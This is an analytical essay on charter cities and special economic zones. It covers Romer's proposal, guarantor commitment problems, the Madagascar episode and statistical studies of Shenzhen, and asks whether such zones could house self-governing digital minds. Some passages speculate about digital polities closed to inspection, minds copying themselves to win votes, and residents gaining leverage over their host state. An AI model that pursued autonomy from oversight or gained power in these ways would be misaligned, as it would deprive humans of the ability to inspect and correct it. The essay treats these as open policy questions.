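# Charter cities and special jurisdictions as templates for self-governing digital minds

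## Special jurisdictions and digital minds: the basic ideas

A special jurisdiction is an area inside a state where other laws replace some of the state's ordinary ones. Examples include Shenzhen in southern China, the Dubai International Financial Centre, and the Honduran Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). The most ambitious version is the charter city, a new city whose founding charter gives it its own rules and administration. The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009 as a way for a poor country to get good government in one place without first reforming everywhere else.

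In the past few years, some philosophers and AI researchers have started to ask whose laws minds running on computers should live under if some of them come to have moral or political claims. One possible answer is a territory, or something like a territory, where they make their own rules. Human zones such as Shenzhen and Dubai are the nearest precedent for setting one up inside an existing state, but the precedent is loose. No self-governing population of digital minds exists, so any lessons drawn from these zones rest on analogy.

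### Sovereignty and jurisdiction

Sovereignty is a state's final authority over a territory, which other states recognise. Jurisdiction is the narrower power to make rules on some subject, judge disputes under them and enforce the result. A state can let foreign law govern some matters within its territory without giving up sovereignty. *Meta Jurisdictions*, a Network Nations essay on building legal spaces out of existing law, gives the example of the trust, an English device by which one person holds property for another's benefit. Swiss law has no native version of the trust, but Swiss firms do good business administering trusts because Switzerland recognises foreign ones under a Hague convention.

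A special jurisdiction is an area within a state, called the host state, where some laws differ from those in the rest of the country. The host state typically passes a law that sets the area's boundaries, exempts it from certain national laws and gives some body the power to write replacements. That body can draft its own rules or adopt another country's law, often with judges trained in that law. The host state also decides which courts hear which disputes, and national law continues to apply to any matter it has not handed over.

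How much authority the host country hands over is a political choice. Mason and Lutter (2020), in *Introduction to Charter Cities*, want the host to delegate everything except criminal law, international treaties and the constitution. They wrote for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes such cities. A resident of such a city could register a company, pay tax and settle a contract dispute entirely under local rules, while keeping the same constitutional rights as anyone else in the country. The host's investment treaties would also bind the city. Mason and Lutter concede that the first generation of charter cities will probably get less authority than this.

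The arrangement's obvious weak point is that a state that keeps its sovereignty can usually take back what it has granted. The best-known case is Próspera, a zone in Honduras with its own tax, legal and regulatory systems. Honduras outlawed the project, but the company behind it kept operating and sued for damages, according to the Independent Media Institute's *charter cities attempting to create a new atlantis* (2025). Economists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem, in which people doubt a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it.

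### From free port to charter city

Kichanova (2025), in *Beyond Freeports*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in London, describes most of the range of special jurisdictions. The free port is at the modest end. Firms there can import goods, work on them and export them again without the usual customs rules and paperwork. A special economic zone goes further. Kichanova quotes the World Bank's definition of one as an area inside a country's borders "where the rules of business are different" from those in the rest of the country. The differences mostly concern tax, trade, investment and labour. These zones have various names, including international business districts in South Korea, economic cities in Saudi Arabia, and prosperity zones in Ghana and Nigeria.

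A common-law financial zone, such as the one in Dubai, has English-style civil and commercial law and its own courts to apply it. Hong Kong, which China calls a special administrative region, has its own legal system and immigration policy. It was a British colony until 1997, so for most of its rise it was not a special jurisdiction of China, which admirers of the model tend to gloss over. A charter city applies the idea of the zone to a place where people live as well as work.

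| Who holds the power over | Customs and tax | Commercial law | Courts | Policing | Criminal law | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free port | Zone has its own customs rules | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Special economic zone | Zone has its own rules | Shared | Host | Host | Host | Host, sometimes with easier permits |
| Common-law financial zone | Zone has its own rules | Zone | Zone, for civil and commercial cases | Host | Host | Host |
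| Hong Kong since 1997 | City | City | City | City | City, with a national security law from Beijing since 2020 | City |
| Charter city on Mason and Lutter's model | City | City | City, for civil disputes | Negotiable | Host | Negotiable |

These jurisdictions can't quite be ranked on a single scale of autonomy, because they differ in both how many subjects they control and how completely they control them. Dubai's financial zone controls very few subjects, but it controls them completely and has its own judges. A charter city on Mason and Lutter's plan would govern far more of daily life than the Dubai zone but would still have less power than Hong Kong, which runs its own police and prisons.

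Special jurisdictions of any kind can adopt foreign law, but they don't have to. Marginal Revolution's *Indigenous Charter Cities* (2024) makes this point in response to the charge that charter cities are colonies under another name. Its counterexample is land in Vancouver that indigenous people control under their own treaty rights. On this view, the purpose of a charter city is to try out ways of governing, wherever the rules come from.

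Most of these descriptions come from people who want more such zones to exist, which matters much more for claims about what the zones have achieved than for definitions.

Charter-city advocates are willing to leave criminal law with the host, since it protects a human newcomer about as well as anyone else. But it might barely protect a digital newcomer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that someone could create, imprison, copy or kill such a mind inside a single computer without any outsider noticing, and that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. Few criminal codes address this. Digital residents may therefore most need their city to have power over criminal law, which charter cities usually lack. Immigration also changes, because a mind that copies itself into a city immigrates and reproduces in one step.

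### Digital minds and the case for separate rules

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and may have moral or political standing. It could be an AI system or an emulation, which is a working software copy of a biological brain. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* reserves the term for AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake because of their mental capacities, so digital minds have moral standing by definition. Bostrom and Shulman leave their standing open, saying that some digital minds might be sentient or sapient, or have some other basis for a claim. The looser definition seems better for thinking about institutions, since governments may well have to deal with such systems long before anyone agrees on what they are owed.

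Sentience may be the wrong thing to look for. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could count as a person in politics without feeling anything, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They do not think today's systems qualify.

A digital-mind polity is a population of digital minds that makes and enforces its own rules. A million AI agents that interact in complex ways on a company's servers are not a polity if the company writes the rules and can switch them off. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) has a category of "free agents", AI systems that would pursue their own interests without an assigned role and might form communities with their own government. It counts none today because humans control every current system.

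The plainest reason to give a digital population separate laws, rather than have it live under existing ones, is voting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that if digital beings have moral standing then they should presumably have political representation, but that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most of the power to whichever of them copied themselves fastest. A single mind that doubled its numbers every day would outvote a city of a million people in twenty days. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anybody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production. A separate jurisdiction looks like a way to avoid that choice, because humans could keep their own voting rule at home while the digital population worked out one that suits beings who copy and merge.

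Digital minds would also have different needs from humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that artificial persons could live on computing power and energy rather than food and shelter, and could survive indefinitely or restore themselves from a saved copy. Inheritance law, pensions and prison sentences are all designed for beings that are born and die only once.

Meditations on Digital Minds argues that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small share of the population it governs, and that a state could quickly become illegitimate in this way if it let a developer mass-produce digital minds on its territory. This is a reason to govern digital minds with their interests in view, but it does not by itself favour a separate jurisdiction. A state might reasonably respond by limiting how many such minds anyone may create.

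There are also reasons to doubt that digital minds should have a separate jurisdiction. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the rights to hold property and make contracts, within the existing legal order, which would not require a new city. Bostrom and Shulman raise a more difficult problem. Because so much of moral importance could happen inside computers, they think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned machines. A digital enclave closed to inspection would largely prevent this. As a partial solution, they suggest using a digital mind as an inspector, which would have full access to the hardware, report whether a crime is under way, and then discard its memories. A charter could perhaps provide for such inspections, but the host would then keep a power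 to search its self-governing residents that few human cities would accept.

Separation also only partly solves the voting problem. The digital polity would still need a rule for counting its own members, and those who could copy themselves fastest would still have an incentive to do so to gain votes.

### What anyone has published

Nobody seems to have published a detailed charter-city design for digital minds. Such a design would have to specify which powers the host hands over, who counts as a resident, how to count copies, and who stops the host from shutting the city down. Writers on digital minds have suggested separate governments for humans and digital minds, but with very little institutional detail.

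The nearest statement of this idea in the academic literature is a set of questions near the end of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's paper. They ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitutional order or relate as two groups under something like a "law of peoples", John Rawls's name for the principles that should govern relations between whole societies. They also ask whether a human could opt in to the constitution that governs artificial persons, and vice versa. A person who moves to a charter city does very nearly this. They write that they "cannot even begin to answer" these questions.

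Several other projects come close. *AgentCity* (2026) includes a constitution for an economy of AI agents working across organisations on the open internet. The agents break goals down into tasks and negotiate rules in the form of smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically). They approve these rules by a ranked vote, designed so that an option that would beat every other option head to head wins. Software enforces the rules and humans adjudicate the consequences. The plan includes a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents. The agents govern themselves to a degree, but the scheme depends on holding a human principal accountable for each one, so they resemble employees with an unusually strong say in workplace rules.

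*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies economies of AI agents partly by whether their boundary with the human economy is sealed or porous. A host country makes much the same choice when it decides whether goods from a free port may enter the rest of the country. The paper aims to keep agents operating safely and does not consider the agents' own claims to govern themselves.

The essay Network Nations proposes an arrangement for AI agents that does not depend on territory. Agents would act through a legal wrapper such as a trust, register their commitments publicly, post collateral against harm and take disputes to specialist arbitrators, all under existing contract and trust law. An attractive feature is that no state would have to pass a law on AI personhood. However, the proposal sets out how agents would deal with human courts and leaves open who governs the agents among themselves.

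The closest thing to a real offer comes from Próspera, a charter-city project. By June 2026, its *A jurisdiction for AI agents* was advertising legal personality for AI agents, meaning standing to act through a Próspera company but no rights as a person. An agent could form such a company entirely through a public software interface, subject to checks on identity, sanctions and ownership. Company formation was the only service available. An agent that uses it becomes a customer of the zone but gets no say in how the zone is run.

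Some critics think even this much is dangerous. When Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed legal personhood for companies operated by AI, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of an "AI-state" in which non-human corporations might govern the human inhabitants (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). A digital-mind polity in the sense used above would govern digital minds, but Harari's worry still has some force, since a jurisdiction that can own companies and trade with its neighbours will have influence outside its borders.

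### A test for transfer

There is no digital polity to observe, so it makes sense to look at mechanisms. A feature of successful human zones transfers only if the mechanism that made it work for humans would still operate for digital residents.

A tax holiday might promise newcomers that they will pay no income tax for ten years. When this works on humans, some people and firms move because they can keep more of their income. They rent homes, fit out workshops and hire locals. By the end of the ten years, leaving has become expensive, so many stay, and the host starts to collect tax in a place that used to yield very little.

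A tax holiday may do little to attract digital minds that need only electricity and computing. If anyone can copy a capable worker cheaply, competition will push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it. In a hypothetical case, a mind earns $1.00 an hour and spends 95 cents on running costs, including 40 cents on electricity. Waiving a 20 percent tax on the remaining 5 cents would save it one cent an hour, while cutting the price of electricity by 10 percent would save it four. A host that wanted such residents would therefore do better to make electricity cheaper, for instance by building a power station.

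The later steps are no stronger. A mind that can move by sending a file has no lease or children in the local school to keep it there, so it may leave as soon as the tax holiday ends. While it stays, it mostly buys power and computing, so local shops and builders gain little.

Unlike the digital minds it hosts, a data centre cannot leave. A tax holiday for whoever builds one would therefore work roughly as it does for a factory, though it would be aimed at the data centre's owner rather than the minds. Whether a tax holiday would be worth anything to the minds themselves depends on the charter. If the charter limited copying, minds might be scarce enough to charge more than their running costs, and a holiday on their income would have some value, though they could still leave the day it ended.

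## The theory: Romer's case for cities under borrowed rules

Romer wanted to change nearly all the rules in a single place at once, whereas a tax holiday changes only one. He arrived at this idea through his earlier work on economic growth. Economists had explained a country's output mostly by its labour, skills and machinery. Romer added ideas, which, unlike machines, any number of people can use at the same time. Poor countries can therefore grow fast by copying what richer ones have already worked out.

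In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, Romer (2010) divides ideas into technologies and rules. Technologies are ideas about how to arrange physical objects, such as combining iron and carbon into steel. Rules are ideas about how to structure interactions among people, and they include social norms as well as laws. In his fishing example, better nets depleted fish stocks when anyone could fish freely. Governments tried shorter seasons, which made crews fish as fast as they could. After several fisheries collapsed, some governments gave each fisherman a tradable share of the total catch, which gave owners a reason to keep the stock healthy. Any coastal country could copy this rule, but politics has kept many from doing so.

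### Why bad rules persist

In his 2009 talk, *Why the world needs charter cities*, Romer explained the difficulty with a photograph of African students doing their homework under airport streetlights. Students like these often own mobile phones but have no electric light at home. The power company had to sell electricity below cost, so it had no reason to connect new customers. The country's president tried to raise the price, but businesses and households that already had cheap power protested furiously. People without a connection stood to gain from the change, but those who benefited from the old rule could block it.

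In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Charter Cities*, a public conversation with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, Romer called looking for a bad person in charge to blame a dead end, because even leaders can't change a shared set of rules on their own. He also described mutual fear in Honduras, where landowners worry that peasants will seize their land and peasants worry that landowners control the courts. Both groups resist a stronger government because they fear the other side will capture it.

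A country therefore needs a better rule for changing rules, which Romer calls a meta-rule. Stockholm found one when it wanted to charge drivers for entering the city centre at busy times. Most residents opposed the charge, so officials ran a seven-month trial, after which 52 percent voted to keep the charge. But they still had to impose the trial on everybody, and the vote was close.

A new city on an empty site avoids the vote. It can charge for congestion from its first day, and people who would have voted against the charge at home may still move there for the clear roads. No residents lose a subsidy, because no one lives there yet. Romer thinks a city is also the right size for the experiment. A village is too small to capture the gains from millions of people working together, and if a whole nation adopts the new rules, no one in it can wait to see how they work before joining.

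Romer himself says that copying has limits. In *Paul Romer on Charter Cities* (2009), an interview with New York University's Development Research Institute, he says that a city's rules have to fit together. Singapore got foreign technology by inviting foreign firms in, while South Korea built up domestic firms that copied or licensed it. Both strategies worked, but a random mixture of the two might not have. Norms are even harder to import, because a charter can't simply enact them. Romer expects newcomers to absorb the city's norms by living among people who already follow them, but this doesn't explain where the first residents get theirs. Aid Watch's *The lure of starting from scratch* (2010) argues that no site is really blank, because migrants bring their culture, habits and animosities with them.

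### Host, source and guarantor

In a question-and-answer page for the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, Romer describes three roles for existing states. A host nation provides land, a source nation provides people, and a guarantor nation provides assurance that everyone will respect the charter. One state can fill more than one role. In one example, Brazil is both host and guarantor. It opens a city on its own empty land to people from Haiti and keeps its ordinary immigration rules everywhere else.

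Romer even suggests that India could fill all three roles, with the central government policing any deal between a local administration and an investor. The political theorist Sagar, in *Are Charter Cities Legitimate?*, finds this puzzling because if the national government can revoke the city's powers, the city's promises are only as good as the national government's, and a guarantor adds nothing. Sagar therefore reserves the term "charter city" for places with an irrevocable grant of authority, a stricter definition than most, and concludes that none exists. Although India's central government could vouch for one of its states, he seems right that a government with a poor reputation can't improve it by vouching for itself.

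### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose that investors put 100 into a port, a power station and housing for a new city. If the host state keeps its promises to the city, it gains 40 from taxes and jobs, and the investors make a profit of 20. If it seizes the assets once they are built, it gains 90 and the investors lose the whole 100. The numbers are invented, but only their order matters.

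| Outcome | Host's gain | Investors' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the city | 0 | 0 |
| Investors build, host keeps its promise | 40 | 20 |
| Investors build, host seizes the city | 90 | −100 |
| Host seizes the city and a guarantor makes it pay 60 | 30 | −100 |

We can solve such a game by starting from the last move. Once the city is finished, the host gets 90 by seizing it and 40 by keeping its word, so it seizes the city. The investors can work this out in advance, so they stay away, and the host gets nothing, although it would have settled for 40. A sincere promise doesn't help much, because investors care about what the host will want in ten years. Even if they thought the host might keep its word, they would need the chance of that to be better than five in six before a profit of 20 could justify risking 100.

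A guarantor changes the result if it can penalize the host more than 50 for seizing the city. That is the difference between the 90 the host gets from seizure and the 40 it gets from keeping its promise. With a penalty of 60, seizure brings in only 30, so the host keeps its promise, the investors build, and the guarantor never has to punish anyone. But the host has to believe the guarantor will impose the penalty. If the host sees an even chance of a penalty of 80, the expected penalty is only 40, too little to deter it.

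A state could benefit from exposing itself to punishment, as home buyers do. Romer told the Council on Foreign Relations that no bank would lend him a million dollars just because he was "a good guy". He gets the loan by letting a judge take his house if he stops paying.

A guarantor can deal with open seizure more easily than with gradual interference, which Romer calls "death by a thousand cuts". He described what happened when Singapore built large industrial parks on the Indonesian island of Batam and outside Shanghai. No government confiscated either park, but a change in Indonesian labour regulation ruined the one on Batam, which had been doing well. In China, local officials hinted that firms should choose the city's own zone, and firms did. Romer had heard that a pile of dirt blocked the road into the Chinese park, and that when Singapore's leader, Lee Kuan Yew, telephoned Deng Xiaoping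 to ask who could move it, Deng did not know.

With the numbers above, a host could keep the city running and take the extra 50 in ten installments of 5. A foreign government that would impose sanctions over the seizure of a port is unlikely to impose them over something so small. Romer's remedy is to have the guarantor's officials help run the police, the courts and the local administration. This probably works better than a threat from abroad, but it also makes the proposal look like colonial rule.

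### Madagascar

Madagascar had a commitment problem of this kind. Foreign garment firms had come during an earlier period of openness and fled when the political climate turned hostile, and by 2008 the government couldn't persuade them to return. *The Politically Incorrect Guide to Ending Poverty* (Mallaby, 2010) recounts how Romer flew to the capital, Antananarivo, in July and November of that year, and returned in December, when President Marc Ravalomanana received him at home. Ravalomanana said Madagascar might try two cities side by side if Romer could find two rich countries willing to act as trustees. He suggested the southwestern coast, where few people lived because of the dry heat.

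The same government was also preparing to lease an area of farmland the size of Connecticut to the South Korean company Daewoo for 99 years. Opponents called the lease treason. Protests turned violent in January 2009, and in February guards outside the presidential palace shot and killed 28 civilians. Parts of the army mutinied, and Ravalomanana soon lost office. The new government's first act was to cancel the Daewoo project, and Romer's plan went no further.

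The Daewoo lease set off the unrest, according to a correction that Devpolicy published the day after Matthew Woolf's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019). Woolf had described the unrest as a popular revolt against a charter city, as people sometimes do. Romer, however, thought that local rivalries had brought the president down and that the opposition had merely exploited the land issue, according to a passage of Mallaby's article in Marginal Revolution's *Sebastian Mallaby on Paul Romer* (2010).

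Madagascar therefore provides little evidence about whether people would accept a charter city, since the plan never got far enough for them to reject it. It is more useful for assessing the commitment game, which treats the host as a single player with fixed interests. The president who discussed the cities with Romer in December was out of office by the spring, and his successors had come to power partly by attacking concessions to foreigners. A government like that gains popularity by breaking the deal. If the popularity is worth another 30, seizure brings in 120 instead of 90, and the guarantor's penalty has to exceed 80.

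Romer's other attempt, in Honduras, ended in 2012 when he broke with the project.

### Colonial rule under another name

Many people's first reaction to foreign officials running a city in a poor country is that it resembles colonialism. Romer answers that colonialism was bad because it involved coercion and condescension, and that giving people a choice avoids both. A Haitian family that accepts permanent residence in Vancouver is not subject to Canadian imperialism. Likewise, only a state that wants a charter city will host one, and only people who like its rules will move in. Romer even ruled out Haiti as a host because, he argued, a government under foreign military occupation can't make a voluntary agreement.

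Sagar thinks this puts too much weight on choice. A poor state that can't attract capital without a guarantor has little freedom to refuse one, and lenders could make aid depend on its accepting a particular guarantor. He proposes also judging foreign involvement by its results, using widely accepted measures of governance. Foreign involvement has some encouraging precedents. The Solomon Islands asked Australia to take over law enforcement in 2003, and the Australian-led mission restored order before its soldiers left in 2013. Medieval Genoa, where rival factions could not trust one another, hired its chief magistrate from outside the city. These cases are a decent argument for borrowing a police force or a magistrate, but a weaker one for having foreigners help govern a new city of millions for decades.

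Another difficulty is who consents on the host country's behalf. In a reply to Lutter's *Local Governments Are Changing the World*, Sarah Moser of McGill University objects to people who accept land from corrupt and undemocratic leaders and then reject the country's laws and norms. Romer's test is whether the government agreed, and in a dictatorship that may mean one man and his family. Sagar partly addresses the land problem by suggesting that a city could buy private islands or reclaim land from the sea. This would protect nearby villagers from eviction but wouldn't give them any say in the agreement.

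### Residents without a vote

Romer defended charter cities that might deny their residents a vote at first, though he never required them to do so. He had lived in Canada for a year without a vote and didn't mind, because Canadian voters held the officials to account. A charter city under Canadian administration could work similarly, with officials accountable to voters in Canada rather than to the city's residents, as in Hong Kong under the British. Romer imagines Sunni and Shia families who have fled Iraq. If the first local election decides which group controls the police, many of them might prefer Canadian police for a while.

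Sagar identifies a flaw in the comparison with Canada. Foreign residents of Canada share streets, hospitals and courts with the voters who protect them, but residents of a charter city thousands of miles away share almost nothing with the guarantor's voters, who may know little about the city or may profit from it. A guarantor such as China may have no competitive elections.

Sagar also doubts that moving to a city means approving of its rules. He imagines a woman in the rural Philippines whose family has fallen on hard times. She must choose between sex work and moving to a charter city that pays women less than men. She moves willingly without endorsing the unequal pay.

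He nevertheless defends cities without elections, on different grounds. He argues that many people put safety and a livelihood ahead of political rights. Migrants from democracies such as India and the Philippines, for example, go to work in Qatar and Hong Kong. He concludes that a city can be legitimate without elections if it protects basic rights, applies the law impartially and improves incomes, literacy and life expectancy. One of his safeguards is a regular, internationally supervised referendum on whether to keep the guarantor. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because it gives residents a vote on the most important question in the city.

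Some of Romer's critics thought that residents would eventually get power whatever the charter said, and that this would doom the city. The Center for Global Development's *Evolutionary Rule Changes Won't Necessarily Doom a "Charter City"* (2010) replies that rules last as long as nobody gains more by breaking them than by keeping them. Drivers keep to the right, for example, because they would soon crash if they didn't. This argument works for traffic, and perhaps for residents who would suffer if their city failed, but not for the host's promise, which needs a guarantor because the host gains by breaking it.

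### Guarantors with no motive to serve

Romer offered rich countries two reasons to become guarantors, profit and migration. On profit, Woolf replies that the investment will look doubtful to anyone who judges the political risk by Honduras and Madagascar. On migration, Sandefur (2012), in *Imagine There's No Country*, regards charter cities as a second-best substitute for letting more people into rich countries, whose voters oppose that. Woolf suspects that migration pressure would just move to the edge of the new city. If shantytowns grew up around an American-backed city in Mexico, the United States would have to deal with them from a distance.

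The guarantor has a commitment problem too. Suppose it would lose 15 in trade and diplomatic trouble if it punished the host, and nothing if it did nothing. After a seizure, it would do nothing. The host can foresee this as easily as the investors foresaw the seizure, so the guarantee does not deter the host.

Giving the guarantor a stake in the city could fix this problem but would create a different danger. Sagar describes a guarantor whose better lawyers win its companies control of the city's ports, where they earn three times the usual profit. The guarantor's own courts would hear the residents' complaints. He suggests splitting the job among several countries, with one supervising the police and another the judges, and having independent auditors report on them all. He admits that such complicated arrangements would make guarantors even harder to recruit.

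The hardest question is what would happen if a host took a finished city by force. When asked this, Romer pointed to the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sagar concludes from this example that a charter city would need foreign troops on call, which a major power or the international community could provide. Sagar leaves unresolved the paradox that this protection would make the city look less like a voluntary bargain and more like a trusteeship, in which outsiders govern a territory for its own good.

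### From foreign governments to private developers

The later movement gave up on foreign guarantors. Pronomos, an investment firm that funds charter cities, gives two reasons in *Why Charter Cities?*: hosts saw a foreign operator as a threat to their sovereignty, and potential guarantors showed "little to no interest". About ten years after Romer's talk, a *City Journal* article instead proposed partnerships between host states and private city developers. The city would set its own rules only in commercial law. Lutter notes that Romer later seemed to stop requiring a guarantor.

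Romer did not want companies to govern charter cities. In *Why I Wouldn't Live in a Privately Run City*, he rejects the idea that a city can work like a grocery chain, whose customers have no vote but can shop elsewhere. He points out that universities and religious bodies with their own disciplinary systems often protected the institution when handling sexual assault. He doubts that the threat of students transferring made officials at Penn State any more vigilant, and he doesn't think votes would have helped, since many students and alumni rallied behind the officials. Victims need a judge whom the executive doesn't control, and he knew of no private system that provided one.

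In PanAm Post's *Why I Would Like to Live in a Privately Run City* (2014), Lutter replied that Romer's examples are not private in a strong sense, because a church or a university has no owner who keeps the profits. An owner might well care more about a city's reputation, because it affects the value of the land. But Penn State also had a reputation to protect, and that may have been a reason to keep quiet. Romer has the stronger argument, at least until there is an example of a private city with independent judges.

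Replacing the guarantor with a developer also leaves the commitment problem largely unsolved. The developer can raise money and build, and it has a strong motive to make the city succeed, but it can't punish a state. The host may seize the developer's own property, so the developer needs outside protection, mainly from treaties that let foreign firms sue a government before arbitrators.

### The three roles for a digital population

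The host of a digital-mind polity would be whichever state contained the computers. The polity would need little land, but it would need a great deal of electricity, chips and a government willing to hand over authority. Romer wanted an empty site so that nobody with a stake in the old rules could object. Such a site is easy to find for a data centre, which displaces few people, but everyone on the same power grid still has a stake. If the data centre pushed up electricity bills, its neighbours might protest as fiercely as the customers who defended their subsidy in Romer's story.

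A host state might also gain much more by seizing a city of digital minds than by seizing a human one. Many skilled residents leave a human city after a takeover, so the state is left mainly with buildings, but a state that seizes a data centre might also capture the residents, whom it could copy and run as workers without their consent. If those workers were worth a further 200, the host would gain 290 by seizing the city and 40 by keeping its promise, so a guarantor would have to threaten a loss of more than 250. Encryption with keys held abroad might leave the host with only the hardware.

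Spreading the population over several countries would also help somewhat. With three equal sites, each host would gain about 13 by keeping its promise and 30 by seizing its share, so a penalty of 17 would deter it. But the polity would then need a guarantor with some leverage over all three hosts. Backup copies abroad would let the population survive a seizure, but they wouldn't free the captured copies.

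The source population is harder to identify. Romer's migrants are families who already live somewhere and can compare it with the new city. The nearest digital equivalents would be AI systems already running on a company's servers, or emulations of people. For the AI systems, the company would be the equivalent of the source nation, because they could leave only with its permission. The company might readily agree if it could keep a copy, but that copy would still live under the old rules. The company would also have lost no worker, so the departure would put little pressure on it to treat its remaining systems better. A city could instead create its own residents, but they would never have chosen to enter, and Romer's whole defence rests on that choice.

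The most plausible guarantor is another state, especially one that controls the supply of advanced chips. Data centres need regular replacements, so if the host broke its promise, the guarantor could cut off supply and leave it with ageing hardware it couldn't renew. The guarantor could also restrict supply slightly in response to small breaches. The weak point is its motive, since few governments wanted to guarantee cities of human beings and even fewer may want a trade dispute on behalf of digital minds. A group of states or an international body would be harder for any one government to corrupt, but it would move slowly and would bring back Sagar's worry about trusteeship.

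An AI company would know how to protect the system and might have money at stake. But it couldn't penalize a state much, and it might prefer to treat the residents as products. Arbitrators could order the host to compensate whoever owned the data centre. Minds without legal personality couldn't bring their own claims, and damages paid to the owner might not help them.

The residents might try to be their own guarantor by refusing to work for a host that seized them. Human workers can do this, which makes a seized factory less valuable. But the host could restore digital workers from copies saved before the seizure and not tell them what had happened. The residents would need a stronger way to hurt the host, and a population with that power would alarm most governments from the start.

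Romer wanted a guarantor to hold both sides to the deal, but in his cities the danger comes mostly from the host, which has an army while the residents do not. A digital population might multiply quickly, control important services or acquire influence abroad, so the host would want a guarantee too. The guarantor would need the power to restrain the city as well as protect it, and both the host and the residents would have to trust it to do so.

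## Statistical studies: what Shenzhen and other economic zones achieved

China built Shenzhen, the world's best-known special economic zone, without an outside guarantor. The city, on the border with Hong Kong, began in 1980 as one of four zones that Beijing created and could have closed. It had many advantages besides new rules, though it is usually the first example cited by people who think new rules in a small area can transform a country. Economists have therefore tried to estimate what zones add on their own.

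### How Beijing set up Shenzhen

The zones were a political compromise, as Alder, Shao and Zilibotti explain in *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (2013). Reformers around Deng Xiaoping wanted foreign investment, but conservatives in the Communist Party thought that renting land and supplying cheap Chinese labour to foreign companies meant selling out the country. Both sides could accept an experiment on a few stretches of coast far from the capital. The other three zones, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen, were also in the southeast, where many families had relatives and trading partners in Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan.

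Beijing set the main terms on tax, private property and land. A foreign firm in a zone paid no income tax for two years, 7.5 percent for the next three and 15 percent after that, while foreign firms elsewhere in China paid 33 percent. Local officials could design most other institutions themselves, but Lu, Wang and Zhu note in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (2019) that these officials' careers depended on the results.

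Some of these officials' experiments were illegal in the rest of China. The state normally assigned workers to jobs, but Shenzhen opened the country's first labour market, where firms could hire people on contract. In 1987 the city auctioned a 50-year right to use a plot of land, although the constitution banned such transfers until the national legislature amended it the following year.

In 1984 Beijing gave 14 more coastal cities most of the zones' privileges. After Deng toured the south in 1992, it extended these privileges to inland cities, including provincial capitals. Governments also moved officials from the early zones to newer ones, so that people who had seen the rules work could introduce them there. But *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, which tracks 25 sets of reforms county by county, finds that new practices often spread before the central government had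 approved them.

Shenzhen's growth was extraordinary, although popular accounts exaggerate its population growth. Lutter compares a fishing village of 30,000 people in 1980 with a metropolitan area of 23 million today, a nearly eight-hundredfold increase, but the two figures cover different areas. The county that became Shenzhen already had about 300,000 people, and the 2020 census counted 17.6 million in the city itself, roughly a sixtyfold increase. Output grew about eight-hundredfold from 1980 to 2008, averaging 27 percent a year according to the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2019), a research body in London.

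In a reply to Lutter, Sarah Moser calls China a flawed model for new cities elsewhere. The Pearl River Delta, which includes Shenzhen, had traded with the outside world for centuries and had Hong Kong next door. Foreign companies had also waited thirty years for access to the world's largest market. A zone in French Polynesia, where a group of Americans hoped to build a floating city, would have none of these advantages.

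### Comparing places with and without zones

In 2010 China's zones produced 22 percent of the country's output and 60 percent of its exports, according to IGC. We can't tell from these figures whether the factories would exist without the zones. To find out, economists use a method called difference-in-differences, in which they compare the change in a place that gets a zone with the change over the same years in a similar place that doesn't.

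Suppose two cities each produce 100 and one of them gets a zone. Ten years later the city with the zone produces 180 and the other produces 150. Judging by the second city, the first would probably have reached 150 without the zone. The zone's estimated effect is therefore the 20 percent increase from 150 to 180, not the city's full 80 percent growth.

This method removes the effect of advantages that stay the same, but not of advantages that start to matter just when the zone opens. Shenzhen had always been next to Hong Kong, but its location helped it little while China was nearly closed to foreign business and a great deal once China opened. No other city had the same location without a zone, so nobody can say what Shenzhen would have become without one.

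Governments also choose where zones go. If they pick cities that are about to boom, the zone's estimated effect will include growth that would have happened anyway. Researchers therefore check whether the chosen cities were already growing faster than others. This helps, but officials may have known about a planned railway or port that had not yet affected growth.

Firms that merely move cause a different error. In the example, if the zone's only effect is to draw a factory producing 10 away from the second city, the two cities end up at 160 and 140. The comparison then shows a gain of 14 percent, although the country has gained nothing.

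### Chinese cities and firms

Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared Chinese municipalities that got zones early with others that got them later. Foreign investment rose, and relocating firms did not account for all of the increase. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose, in *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth ...* (2019), report Wang's estimate of the increase as 58 percent per head. Foreign investment did not crowd out domestic investment, and wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Later zones brought smaller benefits and distorted firms' choice of location more. This makes sense if zones attract firms partly because nearby areas don't have them.

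Alder and colleagues studied 276 cities from 1988 to 2010. A city's output was about 12 percent higher on average after it got a zone with national status. The effect grew to about 20 percent over ten years and then levelled off, so a zone raised a city's output without permanently raising its growth rate. Most of the gain came from investment in buildings and machinery. Productivity also rose in the full sample, but among inland cities the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

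Alder and colleagues tested whether their result arose because Beijing had chosen promising sites for the zones. In inland provinces, Beijing had mostly given zones to provincial capitals, whatever their prospects, and looking only at those capitals gave similar though less precise results. Because local officials might have inflated their figures to make a zone look good, the researchers also checked electricity use and satellite measurements of each city's brightness at night, and found the effect in both.

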